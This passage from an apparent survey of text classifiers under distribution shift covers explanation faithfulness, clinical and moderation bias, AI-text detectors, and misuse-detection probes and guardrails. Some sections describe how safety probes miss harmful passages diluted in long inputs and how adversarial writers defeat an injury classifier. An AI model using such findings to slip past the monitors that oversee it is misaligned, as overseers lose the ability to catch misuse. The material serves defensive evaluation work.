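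However, "untrained" is a little misleading because these classifiers kept their pretrained encoder. The encoder probably responds more strongly to some tokens regardless of the task, and gradients pass through it. The result suggests that a gradient may highlight a word because of pretraining, even if the word has little to do with what the classifier learned from its labels.

Zafar and colleagues also ran the deletion test on both kinds of classifier. For BERT on film-review sentences, these are the shares of tokens they had to remove before the label changed:

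| Order of removal | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 49% |
| Gradient | 50% | 42% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% |
| KernelSHAP | 22% | 26% |

Explanations of an untrained classifier get better deletion scores than random explanations. Counting this as a failure seems too harsh, because an untrained network still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful explanation should identify them. But the result does mean that a good deletion score can't show that a classifier has learned its task.

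The differences between two trained versions aren't necessarily errors either. If a review praises a film in five ways, two networks can rely on different words and reach the same answer. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one possible cause of the differences. They are still a problem for the people who receive the explanations, because a user who was told that one word got their comment flagged might have been told a different word if the developer had retrained the classifier with another random seed.

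### Which model is easier to explain?

Some researchers have used deletion scores to compare models, and one earlier study used them to suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues show why such comparisons don't work. They define *fidelity* as 1 minus the average share of tokens masked before the label changes, and count a text whose label never changes as fully masked. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the two models were about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity was 0.304 and RoBERTa's was 0.118.

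The gap comes from texts whose label never changed, which were 9% of texts for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score is arguably a sign of robustness. If we leave out the texts whose label never changed, the published figures imply that BERT's label changed after about 67% of the tokens were masked and RoBERTa's after about 16%, which reverses the ranking.

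Crothers and colleagues still consider deletion scores useful for comparing several explanation methods on one model.

### Finding a planted shortcut

A more direct test is to plant a shortcut and see whether the explanation finds it. Bastings and colleagues added copies of some texts, with invented tokens inserted, to two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one token always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. In harder versions, a token indicated a label only if a second token was also present, or the order of two tokens determined the label.

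The classifiers trained with these tokens correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing them, compared with 50% for classifiers trained without them. The tokens must therefore have decided the label, so a faithful explanation should rank them highest. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the datasets. The LSTM is an older, recurrent network.

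| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 99% | 97% | 77% | 52% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 44% | 100% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients (best baseline for each network) | 80% | 58% | 100% | 82% |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 99% | 75% | 100% | 78% |

With two planted tokens, a method that finds only one of them scores 50%. The length of the gradient did best on BERT and worst on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Small changes to a method also had large effects, as averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cut the score to between 34% and 46%. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, so developers would do better to test a method by planting a shortcut in their own classifier.

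The test is also easier than real debugging because the planted tokens always predicted the label and appeared in no ordinary English text, while a real shortcut may shift a label's probability only slightly. Highlights are also useful only for shortcuts that depend on particular words. If a classifier associates long hypotheses with "neutral", no single token is responsible for the prediction.

### When nobody knows what to look for

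Everyone in these experiments knew what the shortcut was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where the person using the explanation doesn't know the shortcut. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

Attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the highlights and a map of the tag alone (where 1 means identical) was 0.65 to 0.81 for classifiers that relied on the tag, but it was still 0.46 to 0.61 for classifiers that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur, and they can't highlight the tag if it is missing from the images a developer inspects.

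They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. Some saw explanations, and some were told about possible spurious signals. These are the median answers for classifiers that relied on one:

| Explanation shown | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
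| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

*Concept activation* measures how a label's score changes as the network's activations move towards a concept the user has chosen, such as "stripes". People tended to reject the faulty classifier only if they saw this explanation and knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without prior knowledge. The explanations still made people somewhat more cautious. When people saw SmoothGrad explanations and had no warning, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 3 for a faulty one. With no explanation, it was 4 for both.

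*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as detection. A faulty classifier's explanations can differ measurably from a sound one's, but a developer usually has only one classifier and no sound one to compare it with. With the Nokia headline, the developer would see "Friday" highlighted and have to guess whether it was a shortcut or noise.

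### Explanations on text from a new source

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested five attribution methods on six datasets. Scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures of faithfulness, were often better out of domain than in domain, although we might expect explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar text. They call these higher scores misleading and recommend comparing every score with that of a random explanation.

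Suppose removing the tokens an explanation ranks highest lowers the label's probability by 30 points on familiar text and 40 on new text. If removing random tokens lowers it by 10 points on familiar text and 32 on new text, the explanation's advantage over random removal has shrunk from 20 points to 8, and its score rose only because the predictions on new text were fragile.

An explanation can also become unreliable while the prediction stays correct. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found this with images and scientific tables. So correct predictions on a new source don't show that the explanations are still reliable there.

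Changes in a classifier's explanations can be a sign of distribution shift. *Explanation Shift* (2023) measures the statistical distance between a model's explanations on old and new data, which requires no new labels. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 10% of comments in both March and April, but the words that most influence its predictions are insults in March and a politician's name in April. Comparing the explanations reveals a change that isn't visible in the share of flagged comments, but it can't show whether accuracy has fallen.

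### Features inside the network

Some explanations use the network's internal activations instead of its input words. Concept activation requires the user to name a concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this by learning its own features. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $a$ that is mostly zeros, then reconstructs the original as

$$\hat{x} = Wa + b.$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single idea, unlike a neuron, which often responds to several unrelated ones. A person still has to work out what a feature means, usually from the texts that activate it.

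An autoencoder also has a training distribution. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted one to a small artificial network and then gradually shifted the inputs. As the shift grew, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately and its explanations became less faithful. A version that adapted to the new inputs avoided nearly all of this decline.

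In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on a second group of patients. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to detect Alzheimer's disease using text generated from the records of ADNI, a long-running research cohort. They then applied the model without further training to BrainLat, a cohort from several Latin American countries.

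To explain the predictions, they combined six attribution methods and trained a second network to produce scores close to the combination but more stable. The main measure is how much an explanation changes relative to a small change in the input, so lower is better. These are averages over the labels, with a sparse autoencoder in both columns:

| Task and cohort | Gradient times activation | Trained explainer |
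|---|---|---|
| Two labels, ADNI | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Two labels, BrainLat | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Three labels, ADNI | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Three labels, BrainLat | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The explanations were even more stable on the second cohort, BrainLat, when there were two labels, but most of the advantage disappeared when there were three. However, the three labels also differed between the cohorts. ADNI's were healthy and two stages of mild impairment, while BrainLat's were healthy, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia, so the classifier had no label for two of the conditions in BrainLat.

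Stability is a weak standard. An explainer that highlighted the same words for every patient would be perfectly stable, and this one was trained to score well on the measure in the table. Its explanations were also more stable on BrainLat, where the classifier's accuracy was 55%, than on ADNI's two-label task, where it was 72%.

Mamalakis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-5.1 to interpret the highest-scoring pieces of text. Without the autoencoder, the explanations focused on artefacts such as instruction counts and label-like patterns. With it, they focused on signs of cognitive impairment and known risk factors, which the researchers count as an improvement. But if the classifier used the artefacts, the explanations produced without the autoencoder were the faithful ones. Settling this would require an experiment that removed the artefacts and measured the effect on predictions.

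### A language model's stated reasons

An operator can ask a prompted classifier why it chose a label, but the answer may not describe the computation that produced the label. Suppose a model labels a comment toxic and gives its "aggressive tone" as the reason, then labels the same comment harmless when "Christian" replaces "Muslim". The tone hasn't changed, so the stated reason was at best incomplete.

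Reasoning written before the label can influence it, because the model uses that text as input when it answers. The reasoning may still omit a cue that also influenced the label. Some models write no reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, the model that reasoned in internal vectors followed a planted cue almost every time and left no text to check.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these criticisms and still find it useful for deciding what to test. A developer looking for shortcuts could remove any of 26,335 pairs of words from a 230-word IMDb review. If attribution narrows the candidates to ten words, 45 pairs remain. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to choose which edits to try on a model.

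How well an explanation reveals a shortcut depends on the kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues describe earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". If an explanation highlighted the rating, a reader would immediately suspect this shortcut and could test for it by changing "3" to "9".

If labelled texts are available, a developer can do an easier check before editing any text. Ravuru and Srivastava look at texts that contain the suspected cue but have a different correct label, and compare how often the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue there with how often it does so when the cue is absent. A higher rate when the cue is present could still have another cause, so they follow this check with counterfactual edits. If developers test highlights this way, a misleading one wastes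 one experiment, but a shortcut that attribution never highlights remains untested.

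## What happens in medicine, moderation and misuse detection?

The shift that does the most damage depends on what a classifier is for, and so do the people who suffer from its mistakes.

### Clinical notes: recognizing the hospital

Every hospital has its own abbreviations, headings and templates. A classifier trained on notes from two hospitals can learn to tell the hospitals apart, and if a diagnosis is more common in one hospital's notes, recognizing the hospital helps it guess the diagnosis. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the link between source and label changes after training, which it calls *provenance shift*.

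Let $z$ be the source of a note and $x_s$ the features that reveal the source but have no direct link to the label $y$. These features predict the label only through the source:

$$P(y \mid x_s) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x_s)$$

Suppose an abbreviation makes it 95% certain that a note comes from hospital A rather than hospital B. In the training data, 80% of A's notes and 20% of B's mention drug abuse, because the developers looked for such patients at A. Given the abbreviation, the probability that a note mentions drug abuse is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%. If the two hospitals' proportions later swap, the correct probability is 23%, but the classifier still predicts 77% because it recognizes hospital A as well as before.

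Tan and colleagues built a toolkit that creates such shifts by resampling existing datasets. In training, 80% of the texts from one source had the label in question, compared with 20% from the other. The test sets ranged from a stronger version of this link to its reverse. Both labels and both sources stayed equally common, so only the link between them changed. The researchers fine-tuned BERT with ordinary training (ERM) and 17 other methods, using five random seeds for each. These are some of the worst-group accuracies when the proportions were exactly reversed:

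| Training method | Drug abuse (two hospitals) | Death in hospital (two routes of admission) | Hate speech (two collections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 85% | 40% | 51% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 87% | 38% | 49% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% |

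Downsampling discards texts until every combination of source and label is equally common. With these proportions, it discards 60% of the training data, yet no other method had a higher average. Upsampling instead repeats texts from the rarer combinations.

The comparison puts two of the more elaborate methods at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues define group DRO so that each source is one group, not split by label. A classifier that predicted the label from the source alone would correctly label 80% of the training texts from each source. Its two group losses would be equal, so group DRO would have no difference to correct. Invariant risk minimization treats the two sources as environments, but the label is four times as common in one as in the other. When label frequency differs between environments in this way, the method's central condition conflicts with Bayes' rule.

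Only the drug-abuse data covers two institutions, and ERM did fairly well on it even after the reversal. Notes often state drug use outright. The second task was to predict death from notes written in the first 48 hours of a stay, and its weaker genuine signal probably made the classifier depend more on the source. Even with downsampling, the classifier did worse than chance on its worst group.

Accuracy on notes like the training notes predicted accuracy after the shift poorly, and the loss occurred no matter when training was stopped. But accuracy changed almost linearly with the strength of the link between source and label in the test data, which Tan and colleagues varied and measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' label rates. A straight line accounted for 86% to 97% of the variance in accuracy. A developer can therefore resample the available notes to estimate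 how much a given change in the link would lower accuracy.

The errors affect patients who don't fit their hospital's old pattern. At hospital A, the classifier would attribute drug abuse to patients who don't abuse drugs, and at hospital B it would miss some who do. It is unknown how often this happens in practice, because Tan and colleagues imposed the shift themselves and a complete reversal is an extreme case.

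### Moderation: dialect and identity terms

In moderation, the important shift is often in who is speaking. Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on some groups' ordinary speech, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early findings. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that identity terms can become false signals of toxicity when they are over-represented in abusive training comments. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

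Identity terms and dialect can cause false positives for different reasons. The link between an identity term and toxicity is a spurious correlation, so testing the classifier on harmless comments that contain the term reveals the error. With dialect, some of the training labels are wrong. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English. If similar annotators label the test set, a classifier that repeats their mistakes is marked correct, and worst-group accuracy can't reveal the problem.

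The dialect gap still exists in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios of averages don't show what share of harmless posts a moderator using the model would remove, which depends on the threshold for removal. Unless the two sets of texts have similar content, part of the gap could also come from what people wrote about rather than their dialect.

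Commercial moderation services both miss toxic texts and flag harmless ones. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services between March and August 2024. The table compares two of the datasets they used, each with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The toxic texts in Civil Comments are mostly explicit, while those in ToxiGen, which a language model generated, are mostly insinuations without slurs.

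| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: toxic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's last figure is probably a misprint, since the published accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54%.)

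Every service missed far more of the insinuations than of the explicit comments. The gap was largest for Perspective, but Perspective may well have trained on text similar to Civil Comments, because Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, also published the labels for that dataset. Perspective's threshold accounts for part of what it missed. On ToxiGen, it has an AUC of 82.9 out of 100 but an accuracy of only 61.6%, so a lower threshold would catch many more toxic texts with a moderate increase in false alarms. Google's AUC is only 65, so changing its threshold would help little.

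Results for some groups were much worse than these averages. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical neutral sentences and computed Shapley values for the words. They conclude that the services often rely on group terms such as "black". The services wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group and replies that argue against hate speech, but missed coded attacks, especially on LGBTQIA+ people. The providers may have changed their models since 2024.

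Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed attacks both occur because the systems classify messages by vocabulary and not by what the messages do. Their argument fits Hartmann's results well. They acknowledge that it remains an inference for languages other than English, because the best evidence of false alarms comes from English dialects and the best evidence of missed attacks comes from languages with little training data.

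They tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful and harmless messages that look alike. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two current multilingual models built for moderation. A system passed in a language if it separated the two kinds of message about as well as an individual native speaker. It fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages *grew* with capability. (Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq.)

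An audit that counts only false alarms can miss such a gap. A system that recognizes almost nothing in a language will rarely flag harmless posts in it, so the audit will make speakers of that language appear well treated. But the system will also miss attacks written in the language, and its speakers are the likely targets. According to Amnesty International's 2023 report, which Sabadin and colleagues cite, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia.

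### AI-written text: new genres and false accusations

A detector of AI-written text must keep working as new models and genres appear and as people change how they write. Results from PAN, a yearly series of shared tasks in which teams test their systems on the same data, give some idea of the effect of such changes. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system that combines a fine-tuned encoder with two simpler classifiers. One of these uses 44 measures of style, such as vocabulary richness, which Condrey chose because they apply to any genre. The system's AUC fell from 0.979 on the 2025 test set to 0.891 on the 2026 one. The chance that it scores a random human text as more AI-like than a random AI text therefore rose from 2.1% to 10.9%.

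Condrey takes the 2026 result as confirmation that the measures of style carry over between genres. The evidence is thin, because the same system did much better on the previous year's texts. However, the 2026 texts may be harder, and only a detector trained on similar texts could show how much of the drop in performance comes from distribution shift.

The shift is clearer in another PAN task, where systems had to tell human solutions to problems from AI-generated ones. All the training examples were mathematical, while 84% of the test examples came from other fields, mostly business. Some of the strongest clues in training, such as a "Final Answer" heading typical of one model, never appeared in the test. After Condrey removed such clues, the F1 score of a classifier based on style still fell from 0.886 on held-out training data to 0.690 on the test. Two prompted models, Claude Opus 4.6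 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much better. A system that used their answer when they agreed and the style classifier when they didn't scored 0.850, the best result of nine teams. The prompted models probably benefited from not having learned what mathematical solutions look like in one particular dataset.

Even a detector that handled every genre could accuse people wrongly, because some texts mix human and AI writing. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, add two classes for these texts: human text that a model has polished, and model text that someone has altered to pass as human. Rules for academic writing often allow the first and forbid the second. At thresholds that allow 1% false alarms for each class, a fine-tuned RoBERTa identified 99% of purely human texts, 68% of polished ones, 63% of purely AI-generated ones and 71% of disguised ones. A method that also analyses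 how the argument fits together raised the average over the four classes from 75% to about 83%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a large share of the essays a detector flags can be human-written. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 student essays are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 63% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 32 AI-generated essays and 9 or 10 human-written ones, so nearly a quarter of the accused students are innocent. If distribution shift raises the false-alarm rate to 5% and the detection rate stays the same, the detector flags about 48 human-written essays, and three in five of the accused students are innocent.

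Such a rise is realistic, since the detector in *Hitting a Moving Target* made more and more of these mistakes as the human writing got newer. None of these studies counts accusations, so we can't tell from them how many people detectors have harmed. Condrey's system reduces the risk somewhat by shifting borderline scores towards "human" and giving no answer when the score is very close to 0.5, but this also makes it less useful for catching dishonest writers.

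### Misuse detection: when a short passage matters

Companies that offer language models screen for requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. This screening can fail when inputs are much longer than the training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, missed 14% of short harmful prompts and 99% of long ones.

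The arithmetic of averaging explains this. Suppose a harmful passage has $m$ tokens that score $a$ each, and the other tokens of an $n$-token input score $-b$. The average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{m\,a - (n-m)\,b}{n},$$

which approaches $-b$ as $n$ grows. Take 50 harmful tokens that score 4, ordinary tokens that score −1, and a threshold of 0. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. In one of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.9975, almost the same as if the passage weren't there. The *maximum* score is 4 in both cases, because adding ordinary tokens can't lower it.

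But a maximum can cause false alarms on long inputs, since every extra token is another chance of an unusually high score. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless input triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time if it has 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time if it has 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two operations. Their selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a single ordinary token that happened to score 6 among neighbours at −1 would give an average of −0.3, below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row would still give 4. These are some of the error rates:

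| Classifier | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short harmful inputs missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Same design, with a maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 17.5% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
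| Learned weights, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 14.1% |

Learned weights let the probe concentrate on suspicious tokens, but this wasn't enough when an input had hundreds of thousands of other tokens, unless the training data included long inputs. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe got similar results without long training inputs. But it didn't solve the shift to conversations of several turns, where it missed 26% of the harmful ones, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

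To choose thresholds and compare classifiers, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed attack at 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question at 2. Choosing these weights is partly a decision about who should bear the errors. Ordinary users get the most protection, while students and professionals who work on computer security face more refusals. Missed attacks can also harm people who never use the service.

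By this weighted measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues write that a closely related probe outperformed all the language models, but its error in their results was 2.50%, higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes' advantage is cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower.

A two-stage classifier, or *cascade*, combines the probe with a larger model. The system allows inputs that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the larger model. When it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with either classifier alone.

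It may seem odd that asking the better classifier *less* often helps. Suppose that, of 1,000 inputs, the probe has a clear score for 920 and an unclear one for 80:

| | Errors on the 920 clear cases | Errors on the 80 unclear cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Large model alone | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Cascade | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The cascade does better in this invented example because the probe makes few errors where its score is clear. The cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, and most of the attacks that Majhi and colleagues' word-based filter missed were confident mistakes. The measured improvement is also uncertain, because the error bars are wide and Kramár and colleagues found the best share of cases to pass on from the test results. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

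### Fifteen kinds of harm

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets, covering 15 categories of harm from hate speech to unauthorized actions by AI agents. They relabelled every conversation under one set of definitions, so a drop in performance between sources is less likely to reflect different labelling standards. Three language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 conversations, and people decided the other 12,327.

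Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several safety filters on seven of the datasets and tested them on held-out conversations from those seven and on the two remaining datasets. The F1 scores are for detecting unsafe conversations:

| Filter | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Accuracy, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 81.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 83.1% |
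| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 83.9% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 84.8% |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 87.1% |

Part of this drop occurs because F1 falls when the class it measures becomes rarer. The published scores imply that at least 57% of the familiar test conversations were unsafe, but only between 15% and 24% of the new ones. Prevalence can't explain the whole drop, because the same scores imply that Qwen3Guard-8B caught at least 83% of the unsafe conversations from familiar sources and at most about 35% from new ones. A filter that never flagged anything would be right about between 76% and 85% of the new conversations, so the model's accuracy of 81.5% on them may be no better.

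The filters scored almost the same on familiar sources, so an operator who chose one by those scores could easily have picked the one whose performance dropped most on new sources. The larger Qwen3Guard model also did worse on new sources than the smaller one.

Mo and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to asking one model to learn many different standards of harm. Their system, RouteGuard, first predicts which of five broad areas a conversation might concern, then passes it to one or more small models, each trained for one area. On new sources, RouteGuard was hardly better than LlamaGuard3-8B at detecting unsafe conversations, but it was better at naming the kind of harm, with an F1 score across categories of 53.0 compared with 46.4. Naming the harm correctly can matter to an operator who has to respond differently to a suicidal user and to someone planning a fraud.

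## What evidence would justify high-stakes use?

Before relying on a classifier where one mistake can ruin somebody's health or livelihood, an operator needs to know how often it fails on the texts it will receive. If the acceptable failure rate is very low, checking that the classifier meets it takes a lot of labelled text.

### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ independent test texts. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

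$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Every failure in the test raises the bound, so the operator needs more texts to reach the same conclusion:

| Failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate | Texts needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
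| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

Only texts on which the failure could occur count towards $n$. For example, showing that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful texts takes 3,000 harmful texts. If 1% of traffic is harmful, annotators have to read about 300,000 random texts to find that many.

The texts must also be independent. If 1,000 users supply 300 texts each, and failures on the same user's texts have a correlation of only 0.01, the 300,000 texts carry about as much information as 75,000 independent ones. Labeling errors can also outnumber the classifier's failures. Annotators who mislabel one text in a thousand make about 300 errors in these 300,000 texts, while a classifier that fails once in 100,000 texts makes about three.

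Even a perfect test result applies only to the distribution the test texts came from. If a new group of users later writes 1% of the traffic and the classifier fails on 1% of their texts, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the bound of 1 in 100,000.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a classifier with an extremely low failure rate. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that read three sentences of a story, generated a fourth, and blocked it if the classifier judged that a character was injured in it.

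The filter used a very strict threshold, blocking any sentence with an estimated probability of describing an injury above about 0.18%. This also blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the system could generate replacements, and people liked the results about as much as unfiltered ones. A moderator or a hospital can't generate a replacement, because the blocked comment or misread note belongs to a particular person.

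The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 texts. According to the table above, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 390, even though annotators had labelled every text at least twice.

Ziegler and colleagues had trained the classifier on adversarial examples in three rounds. Contractors first wrote texts describing injuries that the classifier missed, then GPT-3 paraphrased those texts, and finally contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The classifier without this training also missed two injuries, so the test set couldn't show whether the training had helped. The researchers note that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such low failure rates.

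They also measured how long contractors took to find a failure. Adversarial training raised the average from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The classifier missed only two injuries in 100,033 random texts, but people who were looking for a failure usually found one in less than an hour. One of Redwood's researchers later took about 40 minutes to write a blatant description of a violent death that the classifier scored at 0.10%. The team acknowledged that the project fell well short of its aim, and suspected that the classifier had partly just learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples.

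### From test set to live use

An operator can test a classifier in stages, starting with the ones that put nobody at risk, and should decide beforehand what result would stop the process.

1. Test it on labelled texts from other institutions and from after the training period. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, cite the case of Epic's sepsis model, which works on patient records in hundreds of US hospitals. An outside evaluation found that it did substantially worse in use than its vendor had claimed.
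2. Report the errors for each group and label, with the number of texts. No failures in a group of 30 texts still allows a failure rate of about 10%.
3. Run a *silent trial*, in which the classifier labels live inputs but nobody sees or acts on its answers. This can reveal problems that a prepared test set hides, such as very long inputs or text that another program has garbled. It can't show how people will respond to the classifier's answers.
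4. Use labelled texts from the silent trial to estimate local prevalence, correct the classifier's probabilities for it, and reset the threshold. If a false alarm costs $c_f$ and a miss costs $c_m$, flagging a text is worthwhile when its probability of being harmful exceeds $c_f/(c_f+c_m)$. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.
5. After launch, keep labelling a random sample of texts, including ones the classifier didn't flag. In the earlier example where 1% of comments are toxic and the classifier catches 90% of them, 1,000 unflagged comments contain only about one miss. Auditors can find more by sampling heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results. If they check one in ten of those texts, each miss they find stands for ten.
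6. Prepare a fallback for texts on which the classifier is unsure and for periods when it fails an audit. If people are the fallback, there have to be enough of them. In the earlier example of selective prediction, coverage fell from 78% to 65% on the new source, so reviewers would have 59% more texts to read just when the classifier was doing worst.

The audits also tell the operator when to retrain, which a fixed schedule can get wrong.

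### Finding the cause of a drop

If an audit finds that performance has dropped, the right repair depends on whether the inputs have changed or the relation between inputs and labels has. Cai and colleagues separate the two by comparing the error rates on inputs that are common in both the old data $P$ and the new data $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on input $x$ under the old and new labels, and $S$ a distribution over the shared inputs. The total change is then

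$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard, familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}.$$

They choose $S$ proportional to $PQ/(P+Q)$, which is large only where both distributions are. Here is an invented example for a toxicity classifier that moves to a new forum:

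| Kind of comment | Share, old | Share, new | Share, $S$ | Error, old | Error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Sarcastic | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Gaming slang | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 40% |

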